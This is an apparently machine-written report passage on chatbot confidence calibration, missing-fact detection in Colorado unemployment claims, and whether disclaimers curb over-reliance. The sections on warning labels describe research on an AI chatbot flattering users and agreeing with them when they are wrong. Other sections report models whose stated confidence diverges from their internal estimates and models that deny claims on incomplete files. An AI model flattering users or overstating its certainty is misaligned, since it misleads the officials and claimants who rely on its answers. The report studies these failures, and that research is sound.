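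Neither score reveals the weakness of a system that gives every answer the same figure, as system A did earlier. If a chatbot printed "70%" beside all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because seven of the ten are right, and its Brier score would be 0.21. Researchers therefore often report a third score, the AUROC, which measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The chatbot in the table scores 0.64, and the one that always prints "70%" scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. These ten questions only illustrate the arithmetic, and judging a real system would take far more.

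By this score, the best method depends on the model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on difficult factual questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hedge if unsure, its hedges scored 0.82, while its stated percentages scored 0.49. GPT-5's hedges scored 0.53 and its percentages 0.72. Without such instructions, most models' hedges scored close to chance. Agreement among repeated answers scored highest on average.

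### Predictors trained on past mistakes

A separate program can learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 10,000 graded answers by Meta's Llama 3.1. The small model then predicted whether new answers were right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017. A standard method, which asks a model whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of "yes", had an ECE of 0.219.

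Few agencies have 10,000 graded answers, but Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on the mistakes of eight models also worked on other models. It transferred less well to new kinds of question, but adjusting it with 5% of the new dataset, or roughly 700 answers, made it about as well calibrated as a predictor trained on that dataset. The study used quiz questions and database queries, so an agency would have to check whether the approach works on its own cases.

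### Whether the words match the internal signals

A model's internal state often contains better information about its likely errors than its stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal state, to estimate whether its forecasts would prove correct. The probe and the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, but the probe had a lower expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy (0.044 versus 0.093). Forecasts stated with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

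*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models encode a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but this estimate is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence. Using the estimate to steer the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Reading the estimate and steering with it both require access to the model's internal workings, which a court or agency using a commercial chatbot does not have.

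*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model stated with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Across 30 openly available models, the average question-level correlation between the two was only 0.135. Stated confidence was worse calibrated in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Many of the confidence figures from the instruction-trained models were near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish a doubtful answer from a safe one.

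Words such as "probably" could still be useful if each model used them consistently, even if their meaning varied from model to model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely its other answers contradicted it, then calculated the average confidence for each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages predicted confidence with an error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same task and 0.26 for a different task. If the same is true of benefits questions, "I think" could signal one level of confidence about income limits and another about disability.

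The models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but mainly because sentences without a hedge ranked highest. Whether a sentence has a hedge therefore matters more than which hedge it has. When Liu and Cohan removed the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

A developer might instead give the model a reliable probability from another source and ask it to choose the words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tried this with nine models and simulated forecasts of events such as floods. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. These differ because a 70% forecast can rest on a lot of evidence or very little.

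GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, on a scale where 1 means the phrases always rise with the numbers. No model exceeded 0.40 for uncertainty under this definition, though GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 under another. Giving the models the exact summary figures did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in turning numbers into words. An agency with a measured figure would be safer having the software print it than asking the model to paraphrase it.

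### Whether models know anything about themselves

Some critics doubt that a model's stated confidence means anything. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is only more generated text. A model learns from its training how confident people sound, which is different from learning how often they are right.

A model's stated confidence carries some information, since research has found that right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, showed that models could judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct.

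*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave a probability for each before trying. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time.

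Even so, the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at least 75% likely to solve, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise, and research mathematics is very different from benefits work. But a mathematician with limited time would have done better by starting with the problems the model rated highest, even though its percentages were badly wrong.

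The critics have a stronger case if they mean that a model can predict its own errors little better than another model can. When Xiao and colleagues showed two large models each other's answers, the stronger one, Qwen2.5, predicted Llama 3's mistakes better than Llama 3 did. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that another model's internal signals are normally as useful as a model's own, because models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own signals had a small advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are more helpful for predicting what it will do than other models' explanations are.

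A caseworker who has time to check 20 answers can use a model's warning that an answer may be wrong equally well whether it comes from introspection or from general knowledge of which questions are hard. The source matters to developers because they can have a stronger second model estimate the confidence.

### Accuracy on an agency's own cases

Even a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right cannot work out by introspection how often it errs on one agency's cases. A deployed chatbot normally gets no record of the mistakes caseworkers later find or the appeals clients win, so it cannot calculate the rate.

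*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 model versions to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. From a description alone, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04. For predictions of accuracy in different subjects, it was 0.06. The most advanced models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. Showing the models some of their own measured results raised the average to 0.19. A separate model that saw the same results reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the results.

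An agency therefore has to measure the rate and supply it, and a national average isn't specific enough. Curran and colleagues found errors in 45% of answers about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney. All 32 answers that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained an error. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than the models in that study did in late 2024, but a tenancy clerk in Sydney would still need a figure for Sydney tenancy questions.

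To measure a system's accuracy, staff would take a random sample of recent cases, work out the correct answers, run the system with the same documents and settings that officials use, and grade its answers. Most of the cost is expert time. If the system gets 85% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about five percentage points. For a category with only 20 of those questions and the same accuracy, it is about 16 points, so a small sample can't give a precise figure for every type of case.

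The developer can then put the result in the interface or the model's instructions, with its date and scope: "In October 2026, 85% of answers to 200 questions from this county were right." The developer can also use the graded cases to correct the system's confidence figures. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the display should show 80%.

The figure becomes out of date when the rules change, because answers that were right under the old rule may now be wrong. The same happens when the supplier changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar found that even training a model on its own record changed its behaviour, so its description of itself partly fitted the version before that training.

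A change in the mix of cases is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 92% of questions about wages and 64% of questions about self-employment. If three-quarters of the questions are about wages and the rest are about self-employment, its overall accuracy is 85%. If a local factory closes and self-employment questions rise to 60% of the total, accuracy falls to about 75%, although neither the model nor the rules have changed. Separate figures for each type of case would still be correct, so they are worth reporting where the sample is large enough.

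### Doubt about the law, the facts or the model

A caseworker cannot tell from a confidence of 60% why the answer is doubtful. The rule may be ambiguous, in which case a supervisor or lawyer may have to decide how to read it. The file may lack a fact that the client could supply. Or the rule and the facts may be clear but the model unreliable on the subject, in which case the caseworker should check the manual.

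*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related distinction from statistics. Data uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the material, while model uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that more training data can usually fill. Doubts about the law and doubts about the facts both resemble data uncertainty, but an official has to resolve them in different ways.

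When a model gives different answers to the same legal question, the arguments may be evenly balanced or the model may simply be unreliable, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked leading models of the time which side should win in 500 hard questions based on real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports similar instability on the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. An agency could find out more by giving the same questions to several experienced adjudicators. If they also disagree, the law is probably unclear.

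Repeating a question can fail to reveal that a fact is missing, because a chatbot that overlooks the client's age may give the same answer about taxi fares ten times. A developer could test for this by running the question with different ages filled in. If the chatbot consistently gives one answer for a client of 67 and another for a client of 40, the caseworker needs to ask how old the client is.

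## Saying which facts are missing from the file

A worker in Colorado quits within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer says the cut is permanent and blames budget constraints. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. The worker applies for unemployment insurance, which supports people who lose work through no fault of their own. An adjudicator has to decide whether the claim qualifies.

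*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a case in which an employer cut a worker's pay. There are two legal requirements. The cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to the new pay and not accepted it. The file contains figures relevant to the first requirement, but no record of what the worker told the employer.

Suppose that 90% of workers who quit over a cut this large turn out to be eligible. A chatbot that answered "eligible" with 90% confidence would be well calibrated, even though this particular worker might have signed a letter accepting $25. Its confidence level shows which answer the available evidence favours, but not whether the file covers every point the decision depends on.

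When facts are missing, an adjudicator's next step under administrative law is to find them. The US Department of Labor's *Claim Determination Standards Designed to Meet Department of Labor Criteria* (2005) requires state agencies to obtain sufficient facts before deciding a claim, and to take the initiative rather than leave this to the worker or the employer. If another source contradicts the worker on something essential, the agency must tell the worker and allow a reply. It also needs facts, such as that the worker destroyed a machine, rather than conclusions, such as "discharged for misconduct." On the form for grading these decisions, the information gathered earns up to 45 of 100 points, as many as applying the law correctly.

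### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency skipped that step. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's automated system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that pointed to a major fault in how the system imported data. As a result, the system often accused people based on incomplete information. It ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Afane and colleagues note that many people had wages garnished or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered.

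The 93% applies only to the cases in that review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of about 28,000 cases, and the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency later completed a review of fraud allegations against 49,910 people. Its staff checked whether each person had received too much money and, if so, whether the person had attempted fraud. People can be overpaid through an honest mistake, so evidence of an overpayment doesn't establish that they attempted fraud. A chatbot that always answers "eligible" or "ineligible" can fail in the same way, although the original system was not a language model.

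### How often models decide too early

Afane and other Stanford researchers tested this with help from the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its internal guides for training adjudicators. The researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, on topics such as quitting, dismissal for misconduct and availability for work. In 56% of the questions they withheld between one and four critical facts, so the right response was "inconclusive". The other questions contained all the facts needed to answer them.

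The tests measured how often an AI system recognises that a file is incomplete. They did not include adjudicators, so they don't show whether officials make better decisions after reading the system's answer.

The four systems received the same statutes, regulations and guides through retrieval-augmented generation. They were right 84–90% of the time on complete cases. On incomplete cases, they deferred an average of 15% of the time. GPT 5.2 deferred 30% of the time, Gemini 3 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, 8% each. Even with the right legal materials, the systems usually decided cases without the facts they needed.

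The systems did worst when only one fact was missing, the gap that was hardest to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in only 7% of those cases, whereas GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four facts missing. A file that lacks a single fact looks almost complete, and an overworked adjudicator could easily miss the gap too.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. An investigation might have shown that some of those claimants were ineligible, but nothing in the file justified a denial. Such a mistake is expensive in real life, because the Colorado statute reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, defers benefits for ten weeks when the agency disqualifies someone over their most recent job.

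The standard prompt probably made the results worse, because its instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" discourages an answer of "not yet". But an agency that wants short, useful answers might well write a similar prompt. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the 15% is not an estimate for current systems.

### Instructions to defer

Afane and colleagues then gave three of the systems much more detailed instructions to check each legal requirement, verify deadlines and thresholds, and answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. They also told the systems to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the question indicated otherwise. Without these assumptions, a system could defer on almost any file by asking about routine matters.

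| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

With the detailed prompt, GPT 5.2 handled about 83 more incomplete cases correctly and about 19 fewer complete ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, that prompt is better for GPT 5.2 when more than about 22% of files lack a critical fact. Afane and colleagues describe a trade-off between deciding and deferring, but its size depends on the model. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case.

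Asking for more reasoning did not help. The researchers gave GPT 5.2 the detailed instructions and tried five established techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. With these techniques, it deferred on 49–64% of incomplete cases, compared with 90% without them. When the researchers also explicitly told the model to look for gaps, deferral rose to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to 50–74%.

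### A checklist before the decision

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model list what the law requires before it can propose a decision. They write the gap as

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}

Here *R* is the set of legal requirements, *F* is the set of facts in the file, and *G* is the set of requirements that the facts don't support. SPEC builds these sets in five steps, using what the researchers call agents, which are separate calls to a language model.

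1. A retrieval step copies the relevant passages from the statutes, guides and case law without drawing conclusions.
2. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist, *R*, with separate lists for statutory requirements, considerations that may or may not apply, and principles from case law.
3. The second agent compares the checklist with the facts, *F*. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote the supporting passage. Otherwise it marks the item as unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical. Conflicting accounts from the worker and the employer count as a critical gap.
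4. The third agent reviews this work. It can overturn the second agent's findings, and it considers whether an unstated fact follows reasonably from the stated ones.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system gives a determination. If one does, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts to find.

The formula is less precise than the procedure because it treats an unsatisfied requirement as a missing fact. If the file in the pay-cut case contained a signed letter accepting the new pay, the second requirement would be unsatisfied, but no fact would be missing, and the adjudicator could decide against the worker under that provision. In practice, the second agent avoids this confusion by looking for items that the file doesn't address.

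Applied by hand to the pay-cut case, the checklist might look like this.

| Item | What the file contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut | $35 to $25, against a local range of $32 to $38 | Covered |
| Whether it applied to everyone in the same job | Nothing | Missing |
| The employer's finances | "Budget constraints", without details | Incomplete |
| Whether similar workers accepted it | Nothing | Missing |
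| Whether the worker objected and refused the new terms | The worker quit within a week | Missing |
| Loss of overtime or shift pay | The hourly rate itself fell | Not relevant |

A standard model might respond to the case with something like this invented answer:

> The claimant is eligible. A permanent 29% pay cut left the hourly rate well below the local range, so the cut was unreasonable, and the claimant resigned promptly rather than accept it.

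The first half of the second sentence is a fair argument, but "rather than accept it" turns a silence in the file into a fact. A more useful answer would be:

> I can't determine eligibility yet. The file doesn't show whether the claimant objected to the new rate or agreed to it before leaving. I suggest asking the claimant what they told the employer, and asking the employer for any written reply. It would also help to know whether the cut applied to everyone in the same job and whether others accepted it. The size of the cut supports the claim but doesn't settle these points.

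An adjudicator could disagree, because leaving within a week might be enough to infer an objection, and SPEC's third agent is supposed to consider such inferences. But timing alone may not settle whether a worker objected, as Colorado's rulings on a neighbouring provision, about changes in working conditions, show. The Colorado Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019) summarises a case in which a worker stayed for six months without accepting a change, because he had filed a grievance and a lawsuit. Under the same provision, a worker who never complained to the employer can still receive benefits. A model that applied this rule to a pay cut would wrongly drop the question about objecting. If the answer states the requirement behind each question, the adjudicator can spot such a mistake.

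Some gaps also don't need to be filled. The same digest describes a Colorado court ruling that the agency had no duty to seek evidence about conditions at other employers, because the parties had to supply it. Another ruling allowed an award without such evidence. A checklist that treated every listed consideration as essential would delay claims that an adjudicator could lawfully decide.

### How well the checklist worked

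SPEC was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had deferred on only 8% of incomplete cases with the standard prompt and 44% with the detailed one. The model could therefore find most of the gaps when SPEC made it look for them first.

To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in turn.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
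|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of prompts written for each question | 86% | 83% |
| One agent doing all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| Extraction and checking combined | 85% | 73% |
| Checking and review combined | 85% | 70% |

Even a single agent with the checklist deferred far more often than the same model with detailed instructions. Separating the three jobs added another 14 points. Afane and colleagues consider the reviewing agent the most important, but the versions with one or two agents differ by at most five points on 139 cases, which is too little to rank the parts reliably.

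The choice of model still matters, because SPEC tended to decide too readily with Gemini 3 and was more cautious on complete cases with GPT 5.2.

The score for incomplete cases measures only whether a system answered "inconclusive", so a system could score well while asking for the wrong fact. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test in which models picked the right clarifying question only 40–50% of the time, even on problems they could solve with full information.

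The missing facts were also more clear-cut than usual, because Afane and colleagues removed them from otherwise complete scenarios. Real files contain vague statements, contradictions and facts whose relevance is disputed. The researchers tested the law of one state. They have released their code and questions, but the agency's guides remain private, so another agency could try the method with its own guides but could not repeat the experiment exactly.

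### Tests in other fields

Models also answer too readily outside unemployment law. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Abstaining included giving caveats or asking for clarification as well as refusing to answer, and larger models were hardly better at it.

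Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, so an official who sees only the final answer would not know about the doubt. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless abstentions, so the steep trade-off that Afane and colleagues found with GPT 5.2 is not inevitable.

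A more recent paper, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), points to the same weakness. The models it tested abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions with missing information. After some training, one model noticed that information was missing in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%. Training models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it largely eliminated that difference. SPEC relies on the same order, but uses prompts rather than training.

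*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a different training method on school maths problems with one quantity removed and on questions from AbstentionBench. Responses to the maths problems are easy to score because it is clear whether a missing number prevents a solution. Whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" is less clear-cut, so these newer results can't replace a fresh test on benefit claims.

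People who apply for benefits often leave gaps in the file without knowing it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers may omit facts because they don't understand which ones matter. A worker who writes "I quit because they cut my pay" has no reason to know that the claim may depend on what they told their manager. The paper cites a 2025 study in which models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time.

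### The cost of asking too often

Each request for facts delays the decision. Magesh and colleagues report that fact-finding can take weeks while the agency waits for replies, and the claimant may have no income in the meantime. A federal statute quoted in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires states to use methods "reasonably calculated to insure full payment of unemployment compensation when due". In its standard, the Labor Department accordingly warns agencies against investigations so exhaustive that they unduly delay payment.

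Magesh and colleagues provide the closest evidence from serving officials, in a trial with eight Colorado adjudicators and 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. In randomly assigned weeks, the adjudicators used an AI tool that suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions about them. They asked for more facts in 87% of claims with or without the tool, but their questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with it and 3.8 without. The tool saved no significant time, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved AI saw no overall improvement in quality.

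The adjudicators discarded the tool's draft completely only 1% of the time and used it unedited 22% of the time. Two adjudicators said that it often found topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with it. This suggests the tool could help less thorough officials, but the evidence comes from only two people. The trial also can't show whether officials would eventually tire of warnings that a file is incomplete, because the tool never gave any and the adjudicators had no backlog to clear.

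Afane and colleagues argue from the 87% figure that SPEC's advantage would be greater in real work than in their test. That would be true against most of the alternatives, but not against GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions. If 87% of files lacked a critical fact, GPT 5.2 would be right about 87% of the time and SPEC 89%, compared with 80% and 89% in the test, so the gap would shrink. A program that wrote "more facts needed" on every file would also score 87%. The 87% figure may not apply to other claims, because the trial covered only people who had quit. It may also be too high, because adjudicators may ask for facts they don't strictly need.

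Needless requests become a bigger problem when most files are complete. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 files lack a critical fact, and that every error on a complete file is a needless request. GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would make 180 justified requests and 256 needless ones, while SPEC would make 178 justified requests and 88 needless ones. An adjudicator who found that most requests were needless could reasonably start skipping them, and would then miss the justified ones.

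Starting with a quick question that could settle the claim can reduce the delay. In the pay-cut case, the adjudicator could phone the worker and ask about the objection in a few minutes, while finding out how similar workers responded might take weeks. If the worker had accepted the new pay, the claim would fail under the pay-cut provision, and the adjudicator would not need the other answers to apply it.

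## What general warnings and disclaimers do

A checklist such as SPEC requires examining each file. A disclaimer takes far less work, because the same sentence appears with every answer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings of this kind years before officials had chatbots. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it allowed judges to consult a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided that written warnings came with it.

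Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge listed them among the reasons for ruling out probation.

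Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's developer, Northpointe, treats its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court disagreed. It confirmed the limits in the report and added that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Every report with COMPAS scores must now list these limits, along with five cautions:

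- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
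- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. None of them includes an error rate. Only the caution about minority offenders distinguishes one defendant from another, and it doesn't indicate how much to discount a score.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a warning worked. Loomis's judge had the report's caution but still cited the scores, then explained at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this explanation. The judge may well have been right, but the case includes no sentence given without the scores for comparison. An experiment can compare decisions made under both conditions.

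### A test of the court's warnings

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail to past defendants, from a set of fifty, with the help of machine predictions. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended in the following two years.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. The researchers then varied the experiment to see whether anything would make the warnings work.

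| Variation | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially none |
| Information about the predictions' low accuracy as well | Essentially none |
| Participants saw the prediction before making any decision | None |
| More defendants who had committed violent crimes | None |
| Feedback, and a reward for correct answers | Small and statistically weak |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, but particularly when it was closer to the truth |

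In the main version, participants first decided without the prediction, so they might have stuck to their original choice to be consistent. The version in which they saw the prediction from the start rules that out as the whole explanation.

A warning can change someone's risk estimate without changing their decision, because bail is a yes-or-no choice. If someone would detain any defendant with a risk above 50%, a warning that lowers their estimate from 70% to 62% still leaves the defendant detained. The graphical warnings were strong enough to change decisions, and they made people reject the better advice.

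The participants were lay people, and jurors don't normally decide bail. A judge who has read hundreds of these reports might find a warning about national samples more useful. But the court assumed that its warnings would help judges weigh the scores, and this experiment does not support that assumption.

### Labels that change opinions

A label can also make people think less of a chatbot without making them resist its advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, which made it sycophantic, so it agreed with users and flattered them even when they were wrong.

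Some participants saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the conversation throughout. The simplest identified the chatbot as an AI, not a human. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longest repeated that warning and added that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

The simplest label had no detectable effect. The two more explicit ones lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again. Neither reliably changed how much participants believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

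The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit labels shifted opinions by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, with margins of error running from a slight increase to a reduction of about 0.2. The labels may therefore have slightly weakened the flattery's influence. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the flattery had to begin with.

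Flattery in a personal quarrel is an imperfect stand-in for mistakes in casework. People in a quarrel want to hear that they behaved well, and no manual can settle whether they did. A caseworker who asks about taxi fares has little personal stake in the answer and can look up the rule, so a warning might work better there. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish flattery, which concerns users' view of themselves, from misinformation about the outside world, and leave open whether a label such as "may make mistakes" fails in the same way.

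Their labels were easier to follow, though, because the chatbot flattered users in every conversation, so a user could discount everything it wrote. A caseworker who did that with a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would lose most of its value.

*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-generated scientific texts in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text. In one, readers told about AI's limitations found the text no less credible than readers told about its strengths. The experiments measured perceptions, so they are weaker evidence about what readers would do with the information.

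### Experiments in which disclaimers helped

Researchers at the University of Toronto had more success. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 American crowdworkers two logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

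The table covers only the cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| What participants did | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions: followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic questions: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: fully adopted advice that was better than their own guess | 47% | 39% |
| Jars: fully adopted advice that was no better | 32% | 21% |

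On the logic questions, the disclaimer group followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice. Neither change was conclusive alone, but together they raised the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, measured as rates, from 1.17 to 1.62. A difference that large would occur only about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. Participants in the disclaimer group who switched to the chatbot's answer also gained less confidence when that answer was wrong. But the researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind across three designs, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

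On the jars, people who saw the disclaimer became warier of all the advice. Full adoption fell by 11 points for bad advice and 8 points for good advice, but only the drop for bad advice was statistically significant, so the harm from rejecting good advice may not be real. If both estimates are right, the disclaimer does more harm than good once the advice is better in more than about 58% (11 ÷ 19) of disagreements. It looks useful when half the advice is deliberately bad, but it would be harmful for a chatbot that was right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with a caseworker, if caseworkers reacted like this. Measures that counted partial changes to a guess showed no clear benefit or harm.

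*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a university databases course, where 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks with a chatbot tutor available. The tutor explained the first question badly. Students who revised their answers after using it scored an average of 0.1 marks lower, out of 1, and became more confident. When the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, 42% of students left their original answer unchanged, compared with 36% of those who saw no disclaimer. The researchers conclude that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice.

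Both experiments asked people to answer before consulting the chatbot, which probably made them more inclined to defend their own view, as Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge. The Los Angeles caseworkers, by contrast, saw the chatbot's suggestion along with the question. Officials who turn to a chatbot because they don't know the answer have no view to defend.

A little teaching beforehand may not be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. They cite it when suggesting that warning labels may give users a false sense of understanding how the system works, which can make them rely on its advice more. The study's finding may not apply to longer training for judges.

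### Why an identical warning cannot locate an error

The logic of evidence explains much of this pattern. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds that an answer is wrong as follows:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the answer is wrong ÷ chance of the warning if the answer is right)

A general disclaimer appears on every answer, so it doesn't help a caseworker tell which answers are wrong. If 15 answers in 100 are wrong, the chance that a particular answer is wrong is 15% both before and after the caseworker reads the disclaimer. A warning that appeared on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would be more useful. Out of 100 answers, it would mark nine wrong ones and an average of 8.5 right ones, so a marked answer would have a 51% chance of being wrong. Confidence displays are an attempt at this kind of selective warning.

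A disclaimer can still correct a false belief about the system as a whole. Someone who thought chatbots never err will trust every answer less after reading it. This reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The earlier calculation from the Los Angeles data suggests that if the chatbot were right 85% of the time, caseworkers would lose more from the increase in under-reliance than they gained from the drop in over-reliance.

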